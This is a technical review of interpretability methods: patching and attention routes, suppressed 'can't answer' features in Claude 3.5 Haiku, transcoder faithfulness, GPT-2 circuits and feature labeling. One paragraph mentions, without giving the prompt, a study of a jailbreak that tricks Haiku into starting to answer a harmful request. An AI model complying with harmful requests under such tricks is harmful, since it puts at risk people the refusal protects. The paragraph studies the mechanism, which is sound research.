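Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared two interventions on 78 tasks in six small models. Whole-state patching replaces the entire residual stream vector at a site (one part of the sentence at one layer) with its value from another prompt. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a single direction and replaces only the vector's component along it. Freezing attention removed 10% of whole-state patching's total effect across 18,221 sites, and 39% of DAS's. At 4,300 of these sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, including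 when the researchers also patched another part of the sentence. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these DAS effects off-route, and freezing attention removed 75% of their total.

Patching along a learned direction can change attention even when patching the full vector does not. Suppose the two prompts' vectors differ by (3, 0), and a head's attention score rises by 4 for each unit increase in the second coordinate. Patching the full vector leaves the score unchanged. But if the learned direction points equally along both axes, the patch adds (1.5, 1.5) and raises the score by 6, which would increase an attention weight of 0.01 to about 0.80. DAS trains the direction to change the output, so it tends to find such directions. The patch then affects the output through attention, but the model may not use that route when it processes either prompt normally.

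Attention patterns may still matter often despite the 0.90. A patch at the last token can reach the answer without any change in attention, which probably raises the total, and the role of attention also varies by task. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct first names an owner and then has to look up that person's locker code in a list. The researchers replaced the layer 4 vector at the owner's name with one from a prompt about a different owner. Restoring the original attention weights from the answer position in layers 20 to 27 brought back the original output in 71 of 72 cases. Putting the changed attention weights into an otherwise normal run reproduced the changed output, also in 71 of 72 cases. In this task, the full vector acted almost entirely by changing which entry the model attended to.

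*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a similar lookup when a model answers questions about what a character believes. Later heads match a pointer in the query to an address in the key, then copy the answer stored at that position. The researchers identified these heads by how strongly their query matrices read the relevant part of the stream. This is weaker evidence than they would get from changing the heads' attention.

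Freezing attention can even reverse an intervention's result. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a prompt that tricks Haiku into starting to answer a harmful request. Switching off the model's "new sentence" features mostly made it refuse directly when attention was frozen, but it kept complying when attention could change. An intervention with frozen attention can therefore agree with the graph and still wrongly predict the full model's behavior.

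If a graph runs straight from a copied token to the answer even though other positions held equally plausible answers, it is probably missing an attention route. Researchers can check by changing the suspected contributor and measuring the output twice, once with later attention free to change and once with it frozen. If the results differ, they can put only the changed attention weights into a normal run. If this reproduces the change in the output, they can break down the attention scores of the heads involved at both the chosen position and its closest competitor. They can then alter the suspected features only in those heads' queries or keys, which separates an effect on where the heads attend from an effect on what they copy.

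### Features that other features keep silent

The second gap concerns features that would normally be active but that another feature has suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues found an example by asking Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku has no information about this name, so it outputs an apology instead of an answer. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this response. These features get input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so they seem to be active by default. "Unknown name" features activate them further.

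When asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball". Features related to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The known-entity features can thus help Haiku answer without directly promoting the word "Basketball".

Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +5 from the default features and −8 from a known-entity feature. Its total input is −3, so its activation is zero and it sends nothing to later features. A graph of only active features omits both this feature and the −8 edge into it. The known-entity feature's influence score therefore doesn't include this suppression, even though the "can't answer" feature would be active without the −8 input. Ordinary attribution patching can also miss the suppression.

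Researchers can still calculate the inputs to an inactive feature, but it is hard to decide which feature to examine because Haiku's transcoder has 30 million. They can also search the transcoder's fixed weights instead of a graph for one prompt, though many of those weights have no real effect. One way to filter them is to keep only links between features that are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this would discard links in which one feature consistently prevents another from activating.

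### Finding suppressed features

Lindsey and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown names, looking for features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. They then traced the inputs to these features on the Jordan prompt. Known-entity and known-answer features were suppressing the "can't answer" features, all of which were inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt.

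Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make Haiku refuse. Many of the changes also had to be much larger than the features' normal activations, as in the acronym example.

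The same features may help explain a false answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a well-known paper that he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Strongly suppressing them made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually led Haiku to refuse. Haiku apparently recognized the name and treated that as knowing the answer. When asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, it said it could not confidently name a paper. The known-answer features were inactive on that prompt, and activating them made Haiku invent an answer.

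Comparing prompts requires some idea of what the model might have done instead. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more open-ended search for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. This search would find the "can't answer" feature in the example above, because removing the known-entity feature raises the input from −3 to 5. But if a second feature also contributed −8, the input would be −11, and removing only one of the two would raise it to −3. Researchers would have to remove both together, as with other redundant causes.

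*DifFRACT* shows that this kind of suppression also occurs in an image-generating model. Its graphs contain features that suppress a competing concept through negative edges. Switching the image to the competing concept required changing both the features of the current concept and the features suppressing the competing one. Strengthening a single feature for the competing concept does not switch the image.

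Suppression is likely if removing a feature changes the output much more than its influence score predicts, and features missing from the graph become active. To check for it, a researcher can run a similar prompt on which the model behaves differently, list the features active only there, and trace their inputs on the original prompt. If one of them has a strong negative input, the researcher can remove the source of that input and see whether the feature activates and the output changes, then repeat the removal while holding the feature at zero. If the output then stays close to its original value, the source was acting mainly by suppressing that feature.

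## When the methods give different accounts of one behaviour

Different methods can give different accounts of the steps that lead a model to the same prediction. The greater-than task is a useful test case because researchers have studied it in GPT-2 small with path patching, per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders. To complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model has to carry the start year to the last token and give higher probability to numbers above 32.

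### Greater-than by path patching

Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and found that MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects. These MLPs depend on attention heads for the start year. They found that MLP 9 relies on head 9.1, MLP 8 relies on six heads in layers 5 to 8, and MLPs 10 and 11 rely heavily on earlier MLPs.

The team used the logit lens to see which years each component favors. The heads attend to the start year and favor it, so they seem to copy it to the last token. MLP 8 also favors the start year. MLPs 9 and 10 favor all later years, and MLP 11 favors roughly the next 50. MLP 8 therefore seems to pass on the start year for later blocks to use, which fits the earlier finding that most of its effect is indirect.

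The team then fed the real start year only through the circuit's paths and gave the rest of the model a start year ending in 01. The model kept 89.5% of its original score. When the team swapped the two inputs, the model favored invalid years.

The circuit doesn't show how the MLP blocks compare two numbers. No single neuron in MLP 10 can make this comparison, because a neuron always writes the same vector, scaled up or down, while the set of valid years depends on the start year. The ten most important neurons together roughly perform the comparison.

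Chen and colleagues checked these links with UNPACK, which divides up credit for the answer without patching anything. Once they excluded layer 0, whose components rank high everywhere, most of the links held up. MLP 8 was the largest contributor to MLP 9, and six of the seven heads had one of MLPs 1 to 3 among the top three contributors to their values, consistent with Hanna and colleagues' fuller circuit. But MLP 8 ranked only 27th among the contributors to MLP 11, and head 8.8 ranked 31st among those to MLP 8. These mismatches don't show that either method is wrong, because the size of a contribution doesn't determine whether it is necessary. Gradient estimates also differ from patching on this task. Ordinary attribution patching found 70.1% of the five most important heads in GPT-2, and the best corrected version in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) found 83.2%.

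### Greater-than by transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues traced a shorter chain, from layer 0 features for two-digit numbers through head 9.1 to features in layer 10. To find out what a layer 0 feature responds to, they took the dot product of its encoder vector with every token's embedding and looked at which tokens scored highest. When they checked the fixed weights, the strongest connections through head 9.1 to the layer 10 features again came from features with two-digit numbers among their top tokens, although only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

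Dunefsky and colleagues' account suggests that MLP 10 might make the comparison through a few features, each of which responds to a certain range of start years and favors the years that follow. The account leaves out MLPs 8, 9 and 11, but the team was studying layer 10, so the omission isn't evidence that the other MLPs don't matter. The two accounts also differ on head 9.1, which Hanna and colleagues connect to MLP 9 and Dunefsky and colleagues connect to features in layer 10. Both connections can exist, since MLPs 9 and 10 both read the residual stream.

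*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies the same task with cross-layer transcoders. The team trained about 590,000 features and built an attribution graph for one prompt, with a start year of 1711. For each of the ten most likely answers, they took the 16 features with the largest edges to that answer's logit. They then varied the start year and recorded which answers each feature favored.

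Some of these features fit the task less well than expected. The top feature for the answer "18", in layer 8, favors years above about 12, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year. Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and favors answers from 10 to about 30, and a third is active only when the start year is 11. The feature ranked 14th out of 137 favors small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. One feature favors even numbers when the start year is odd. In ordinary text, it also activates before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests that it represents contrast in general.

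| Step | Path patching | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the start year | MLPs 1 to 3 | Layer 0 features for two-digit numbers | Not examined |
| Moving it to the last token | Seven heads in layers 5 to 9 | Head 9.1 | Visible as edges, but heads are not nodes |
| Passing it to later MLPs | MLP 8 | Not examined | Not examined |
| Favoring later years | MLPs 9 to 11 | Layer 10 features for ranges of start years | General "large number" features and narrow lookup features |

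Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues chose the features whose activations varied most over 100 start years, which favors features that depend on the start year. Goodfire chose features from a single prompt and notes that using more prompts might remove distracting features. Goodfire also ranked features by their direct edges and looked only at the last token, so its analysis could not find indirect contributors further back.

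The transcoders may also be the reason some of the features are narrow. According to the joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in a model. Other researchers found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix when adding, but attribution graphs show separate lookup features for different combinations of inputs. Similarly, Hanna and colleagues found that start years are arranged in order in the input to MLP 8. But removing the dimensions that carry this order hardly changed GPT-2's performance, so it isn't clear that the lookup features hide anything the model needs.

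A third possible reason is that cross-layer features can write to several layers. Judging by their feature numbers, all nine features that Goodfire describes in detail belong to layers 7 to 9. In the original model, MLP 10 has a much larger direct effect than MLP 8. A cross-layer feature in layer 8 can also write to the outputs of MLPs 9, 10 and 11, so it may combine work that the model does in several steps.

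### Merging repeated features or skipping steps

Combining layers is the main reason to use cross-layer transcoders. In Ameisen and colleagues' Copenhagen example, features in layer 1 replaced the long chain of similar features. This shortens the graph and makes broken chains less likely. With per-layer transcoders, the trace stops at any layer whose transcoder has no Copenhagen feature, even if the transcoders for all the earlier layers have one.

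The same example shows a drawback of the cross-layer graph. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then strengthen each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph does not show these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfaithful if the original model also has them.

A single cross-layer feature is a reasonable summary when several layers add to the same feature, acting like one large MLP. But if one layer computes an intermediate result that a later layer turns into something else, merging the layers removes a real step from the explanation.

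*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 study, demonstrates the problem in a model whose steps are known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

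g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The sum e + f is therefore 1 when a XOR b is true, and g + h is likewise 1 when c XOR d is true. The output i is 1 only when both sums are 1.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. The per-layer transcoder also recovered the second step, because its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h. The cross-layer transcoder had no active features in the second layer, and eight of its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Its graph runs from the inputs to i without passing through e, f, g and h, although the original model can't compute i without them.

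A lookup table can do this because only four combinations of inputs make the expression true. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 1) is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Three more features of this kind cover the other three true cases.

### Why training favors the shortcut

The sparsity loss mostly penalizes active features, so once a first-layer feature is active, letting it write to later layers as well adds little to the loss. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The loss depends on the length of the four vectors joined into one longer vector, which is √4 = 2. If four separate features wrote one such vector each, their lengths would add up to 4. The tanh function can widen the gap, because a strongly active feature adds a penalty of about 1 however many layers it writes to, while four add about 4. Some transcoders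 instead fix the number of active features, so extra decoder vectors add no penalty.

A one-step version of a long computation may need far more features than the original has neurons, which could discourage shortcuts. But the loss does not penalize features that are inactive on a given input, so a large lookup table can still incur little penalty. The researchers also note that their example model has only 16 inputs, and that a lookup table may be impractical for many of the computations in a language model.

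Commenters on the study questioned how much the shortcut matters. One pointed out that a single layer could do the whole task. A researcher replied that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and the original used two steps. Another commenter cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original model gives e = 2 and i = 1, but four lookup features of the kind above would all give 0, even though the two mechanisms agree on all the training inputs. The researcher liked the test but considered faithfulness a stricter requirement, since two different circuits can agree on every input.

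A direct fix would be to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately, so that a feature writing to four layers is penalized as much as four features. The study did not test this. A reader who had tried it on Qwen3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five, an 80-layer model would need about 400 sets of decoder vectors instead of 3,240, but features could still skip steps within those five layers.

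### Evidence from language models

The study also looked for signs of shortcuts in real models. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained in otherwise the same way had similar numbers in every layer, so the activations are unlikely to be the cause. In the joint report, however, Lindsey and colleagues note that the number of active features generally rose through the model and dropped sharply only in the last few layers.

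For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers measured how much features in each layer contributed to the top answer's logit. All layers contributed about equally with per-layer transcoders, but almost all of the contribution came from the first two with a cross-layer transcoder. This result is weaker than it looks because a cross-layer feature gets credit in its own layer for everything it writes to later ones. Correctly merging features that repeat across layers would also move credit to early layers. The two sets of transcoders also came from different projects, so differences in training may explain part of the result.

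The most detailed comparison uses a passage from the MIT License, a software license that Gemma has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, two groups of features produce this answer: one promotes all forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling", and the other promotes present-tense verbs in a list. The researchers concluded that Gemma uses general grammar here, with some memorized information that corrects the result.

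The cross-layer graph also has a feature for forms of "sell" and one that is active at every comma in this list. Both get most of their input from features in the first two layers, which respond to specific tokens or are active almost everywhere. This suggests that the model looks up the answer from the memorized words and does not use general grammar.

The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense features in the cross-layer graph, so they tested whether these features were specific to the license. The features were active at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Setting them to −0.7 times their usual strength made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented license. This shows that Gemma responds to these directions in more than one context, but it is weaker evidence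 that they produce "sell" in the normal run, where their activations are never negative.

The researchers accept that either account could be right. Gemma may use a lookup here, in which case the per-layer transcoders have added a step that doesn't exist. One reader objected that the cross-layer transcoder might have missed one feature in the middle of the model. A researcher replied that this was the point, since the sparsity loss encourages such omissions. One example can't show how common they are, and the researchers call their evidence from real models preliminary.

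### Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too

A per-layer graph can't settle the question, because per-layer transcoders can also learn the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example with a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these features. Olah then changed the training data so that about 5% of it was a single list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature just for this list. The original layer treats this list like any other, so the transcoder had memorized something that the model had not.

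The sparsity loss is again part of the cause, because the ordinary solution needs three active features for the repeated list and the memorized solution needs one. The extra feature appeared only with both repetition and pressure for sparsity.

The two mechanisms give the same output on the repeated list but respond differently when the list changes. Suppose the special feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to the first three places. On the repeated list it writes 1, 1, 1, which is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the correct output is 0.9, 1, 1, but the special feature writes 0.9, 0.9, 0.9.

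The Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input, captures this difference. Olah added a penalty for differences between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's, which removed the memorized feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as preliminary, has low confidence in its claims, and did not test the penalty on a language model.

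A comparison of Jacobians in larger models suggests that the mismatch also occurs outside toy examples. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested six Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the cosine similarity to the original MLP block's Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 lower for the transcoders than for a small set of the block's own neurons. Transcoder features that closely resembled single neurons accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' match. This is a reason not to use the transcoders as the standard for judging cross-layer graphs, though it doesn't show that they skip or invent steps.

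### Warning signs and the handoff test

Several patterns suggest that a transcoder graph may not follow the model's own steps:

- A cross-layer transcoder has many more active features in early layers than in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained on the same model do not.
- A layer has few or no active features in the graph, but ablating its neurons changes the answer.
- A per-layer graph contains a feature that works in many contexts and has no counterpart in the cross-layer graph.
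- A feature is active on only one passage that occurs often in the training data. The model may have memorized the passage, but the transcoder may also have done so by itself.

Researchers can test whether a step is real by preventing the second layer from reading the first layer's output in the original model. In the hand-built model, they would remove e, f, g and h from the second layer's input while leaving them in the residual stream. Neuron i then computes ReLU(−1), which is 0 for every input, so the model never evaluates the expression as true. If the two layers had only been adding to the same feature in parallel, the behavior would have remained.

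Path patching can serve the same purpose in a language model. The sender is the suspected intermediate feature, and the receiver is the input to the later MLP that might use it. Repeating the test with a random direction scaled to the same size shows whether the effect is specific to the feature.

The result needs careful interpretation because each feature in the Copenhagen chain helps activate the next, so breaking one link could weaken the answer even though every layer represents the same city. It therefore helps to compare what the two layers write. If the later layer writes in roughly the same direction as the earlier one, it is probably amplifying the feature, whereas an unrelated direction suggests that it is probably computing something new. The behavior may also survive a blocked route because other layers supply the same information, so researchers may have to block several routes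 at once.

Hanna and colleagues' patching experiments come close to this test on the greater-than task. MLP 8 affects the answer mostly through later MLP blocks, and MLPs 9 and 10 do not just repeat its output. This is good evidence that GPT-2 uses MLP 8 for an intermediate step. Researchers could test whether Goodfire's layer 8 features skip this step by removing what MLP 8 writes along those features' directions from the inputs of MLPs 9 to 11, then checking whether the model still favors later years.

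## Working out what an indirect contributor does

Once researchers know which later components depend on an indirect contributor, they can ask what information it gives them. They usually interpret a component by projecting its output onto the vocabulary to see which words it promotes. This works for a head that copies a name into the prediction. But an indirect contributor matters because of what it writes in directions that a later component reads, and the unembedding matrix may hardly read those directions. The promoted words may then look like nonsense or suggest a role that the component doesn't have.

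### Reading a component in its receiver's terms

The alternative is to project the contributor's output, a vector c, onto the weights the receiver uses to read the residual stream. The calculation depends on which of the receiver's inputs c reaches.

| Receiver's input | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron or transcoder feature | c · e | How much c raises or lowers the input |
| Head's query | cᵀ W_QK (x₁ − x₂) | How much c favors attending to position 1 over position 2 |
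| Head's key | x_qᵀ W_QK c | How much more attention the position with c attracts |
| Head's value | W_OV c | What the head writes if it attends fully to the position with c |

Here e is the vector the neuron or feature uses to read the stream, x_q is the stream at the attending position, and x₁ and x₂ are the streams at two positions it could attend to. The formulas omit normalization.

For a head that changes a name mover's query, x₁ would be the residual stream at "Mary" and x₂ the stream at "John". Such a head can score zero on direct logit attribution and still determine which name the name mover copies.

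Oskin tested how much the choice of scoring terms matters for links between components inside a 12-layer model. Scoring the sender through the vocabulary and the receiver in its own layer's terms gave a correlation of −0.02, which would suggest no connection. Scoring both in the receiver's terms gave +0.28 for the same links and beat a random control of the same size in 76% of cases. This is good evidence that the links exist, but the correlation is too weak to show exactly what each link carries.

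To find out how a token is represented in a given layer, Oskin put it at a fixed position in 16 different texts and averaged the vectors that entered that layer's MLP block. Repeating this for every candidate token gives a table that needs no training. Comparing a neuron's input weights with the table then predicts which tokens activate it most. Oskin checked the predictions by substituting tokens into 16 other texts. Agreement on the top eight of 512 tokens was 58.9% after correcting for chance, compared with 7% when Oskin projected the same weights onto the vocabulary.

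The predictions are good only for the first few tokens and were worse than chance for the top 256. Attention values are easier to interpret because no nonlinear function follows them. In a test with 256 candidate tokens, agreement for single channels of a head's value vector was 84% for the top eight tokens and 89% for the top 64. For neurons, agreement fell from 60% to 28%.

Many signals also don't correspond to any one word or topic. About 72% of a typical neuron's response to its top 40 tokens came from tokens that the model's embeddings don't group together. Oskin sorted these tokens by how many layers before the neuron the components supplying them were, and the resulting groups were often grammatical. For one neuron, a group included "can", "may", "could" and "should".

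Interpreting components in terms of the later components that receive their output also reveals some that a ranking by direct effect misses. About a quarter of the model's components contributed to predictions but were never among the strongest direct contributors. When Oskin ranked components by what they supplied to those strongest contributors, a third of the top-ranked components came from this quarter.

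A component can be active whenever the receiver is and still send it nothing, because both may respond to the same earlier signal. Oskin found that ranking the receiver's supposed sources by their similarity to it worked about as well as ranking them by what they actually wrote into its input. Only removing components distinguished the two explanations. When Oskin removed 24 earlier components at random, what they had written predicted the receiver's losses slightly better than similarity did.

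### From a list of candidates to a test

These projections suggest what a contributor might be sending. To test a suggestion, researchers can work through five steps:

1. Name the receivers and the input through which the contributor reaches them. Path patching gives both.
2. List what the contributor could be sending. For a head, the tokens it attends to and the earlier heads that supply its values narrow the list.
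3. Build prompts that change one candidate at a time and keep the others fixed.
4. Predict how each change should affect the receiver, such as which name a name mover will attend to.
5. Patch the contributor's activation from each prompt into the original run, along only the path to the receiver. Check the receiver's response first, then the output.

The order in step 5 matters because the receiver's response tests the claim more directly than the output does. The output can change for reasons unrelated to the proposed signal, or stay the same because a backup component compensates.

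### What the S-inhibition heads send

Wang and colleagues did most of this for the four S-inhibition heads, which attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers avoid the first "John". The S-inhibition heads could use a token signal ("avoid the name John") or a position signal ("avoid the place where the repeated name first appeared"). In an ordinary prompt, both signals would make the name movers avoid the same word.

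The team separated the token and position signals by taking the heads' output from altered prompts. Replacing both names with random ones, but keeping their order, leaves only the position signal intact. Swapping the first two names keeps the token signal but reverses the position signal. Making Mary the repeated name reverses both. The table shows these changes applied to the store prompt, so a positive logit difference favors Mary.

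| Names in the altered prompt | Position signal | Token signal | Measured logit difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Tom and Alice … Tom | Original | Unrelated | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Original | Reversed | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Mary and John … John | Reversed | Original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Alice and Tom … Tom | Reversed | Unrelated | −1.96 | −2.31 |
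| John and Mary … Mary | Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The last column uses the team's approximation

logit difference = 2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed token signal. Reversing the position signal therefore changes the logit difference by about 4.6, more than twice as much as reversing the token signal. The two effects nearly add up. The measured values are all slightly above the formula's, by 0.28 on average, so a small part of the preference for Mary probably doesn't depend on either signal.

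As expected, the name movers attended to "John" and copied it when both signals were reversed. Together, the two signals accounted for the whole average difference in the name movers' attention to the two names. However, the team replaced the entire output of the four S-inhibition heads instead of patching only the path to the queries, because the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers also affect one another. The logit differences therefore include any other effects of the S-inhibition heads.

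The experiment shows that position matters, but it doesn't show how the heads represent position. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to give the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Adding text before the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.56 without the text and 3.57 with it), so the signal doesn't depend on absolute position. But the added text changed neither the distance between the occurrences nor the order of the names, so the signal could also mean "avoid the first name". Prompts that vary the distance but keep the order would help distinguish these explanations.

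### Narrow channels between heads

*Talking Heads* found evidence for the second explanation by looking at the heads' weights. In GPT-2 small, a head's output-value matrix has 768 rows and columns, but the head can write in only 64 independent directions. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into 64 parts:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each part reads one direction in the residual stream and writes in one direction, with a strength given by s. To find the parts that a later head reads, the researchers used a composition score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced:

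‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

W₁ is the sender's matrix, W₂ is the matrix the receiver reads with, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A high score means that the sender writes in directions the receiver reads. The score was too noisy to be useful for whole heads, and pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The scores for single parts of heads were much clearer. One part of S-inhibition head 8.6, scored as a sender to name mover 9.9, was five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant part, while duplicate-token head 3.0 reached the S-inhibition heads mainly through two parts.

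The researchers then tested whether the model uses these narrow channels. Removing the highest-scoring part of an S-inhibition head usually reduced head 9.9's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%, but removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. They also replaced the output of head 8.10 with vectors of different lengths along its dominant direction. Vectors pointing one way steered head 9.9 away from the first name, and vectors pointing the other way steered it away from the second, whichever name was right. These vectors came from the weights and contained nothing about John or Mary, so the channel can carry a position signal without a token signal. This fits Franco and colleagues' earlier finding that other heads mark a name as the second item in a pair.

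Patching the S-inhibition channels between closely matched prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the names, so these channels carry much of the signal that determines which name the model predicts. However, patching them switched the predicted name on only 35% of prompts.

With more than two items, one direction is not enough to select any given item. In a made-up task, the prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing one. Changing one channel moved head 9.9's attention only to the first or last object. Changing three channels together could move it to any object in a short list. Each position in the list had its own region of the three-dimensional space, but these regions began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

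The researchers then set the three channels according to the right answer's place in the list. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four objects. Because the intervention used the right answer, it shows that the channels can control which object the model picks, but not that the model normally fails because it sets them wrongly.

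The method has worked less well elsewhere, giving no clear result for the key link between previous-token and induction heads. The researchers also relied on a circuit that others had already mapped. They could not calculate query and key scores for models that rotate queries and keys by position.

### Labeling transcoder features

Ameisen and colleagues labeled each transcoder feature using text that activates it, the words it directly promotes or suppresses, and its connections in the attribution graph. Activating text is most useful in early layers, where many features respond to particular words. Promoted words are most useful in late layers, where features such as "say DAG" act on the output. Most features in the middle layers take more work to label, and their promoted words often have the same weakness as any projection onto the vocabulary. The graph's edges can show what these features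 respond to and which later features use them.

In the team's acronym example, three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. All three had positive edges to the same later features, which depended only on the word starting with D. The team therefore treated them as one unit, called a supernode. Ideally, the features in a supernode promote one another, and their effects on any later feature have the same sign.

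Grouping features into supernodes makes a graph readable, but it also builds the researcher's interpretation into the graph. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by activating text, output or edges, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. Their Michael Jordan supernode included a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name. Supernodes are also hard to compare between prompts. No feature was active on all 12 prompts the team tried that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", so a "say during" supernode would have different members on different prompts.

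### How a "6 + 9" feature got the wrong label

Researchers can check labels more strictly on addition because they can test a feature on every problem of a given size. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" and recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

Researchers had labeled one feature "sum ends in 5" based on ordinary text. Across the full set of sums, however, it was active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The mistake was easy to make because the answer to such a sum always ends in 5. Looking at the words the feature promotes would not have helped, since it also directly raises the logits of numbers ending in 5. The sum 27 + 48 can distinguish the two labels, because its answer ends in 5 but it should not activate a "6 + 9" feature.

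The feature's incoming edges give another reason to doubt the first label. If a feature gets its input directly from the two final digits, that input is the sum of one term for each digit. Writing f(a, b) for the total input,

f(6, 9) + f(7, 8) = f(6, 8) + f(7, 9)

because both sides contain the same four terms. Suppose the feature is active when f is above zero. If it is active for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, the left side is positive, so it must also be active for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. A general "sum ends in 5" feature therefore needs an intermediate step. The "6 + 9" feature is one such step. It activates a later feature that does represent sums ending in 5, which also gets input from a "7 + 8" feature.

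The team tested this chain by reversing the activations of the features for numbers ending in 6. This suppressed the "6 + 9" features and the later "ends in 5" features, but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. It also changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98. The final 8 would fit adding 9 to itself, but suppressing the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to itself, so the team cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

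Some features wrongly seemed to respond to only a few inputs because those inputs were common in the sample text. Researchers can rarely check every possible input in ordinary language, but they can write down the most plausible alternative to a feature's label and look for prompts where the two labels imply different responses.

### Automatic labels and how researchers score them

Labeling one graph by hand can take an hour or two, so several groups have tried to automate it. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a method first posted in 2025. A language model writes about five short prompts related to the original one, and the method records where each feature is most active in them. Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles: detecting one word, detecting several related words, responding to a relationship, or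 promoting an upcoming word.

For example, one feature was active on "is" in the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the new prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", usually just before the word "capital", so the method labeled it "say capital". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

To score the supernodes, the team suppressed those for one answer, amplified those for another, and checked whether Gemma 2 2B gave the second answer. One control used random features, with the same number in each layer. The other used the most influential features in the graph, matched to the labeled ones in total influence.

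| Question | Pairs tested | Labeled supernodes | Random features | High-influence features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

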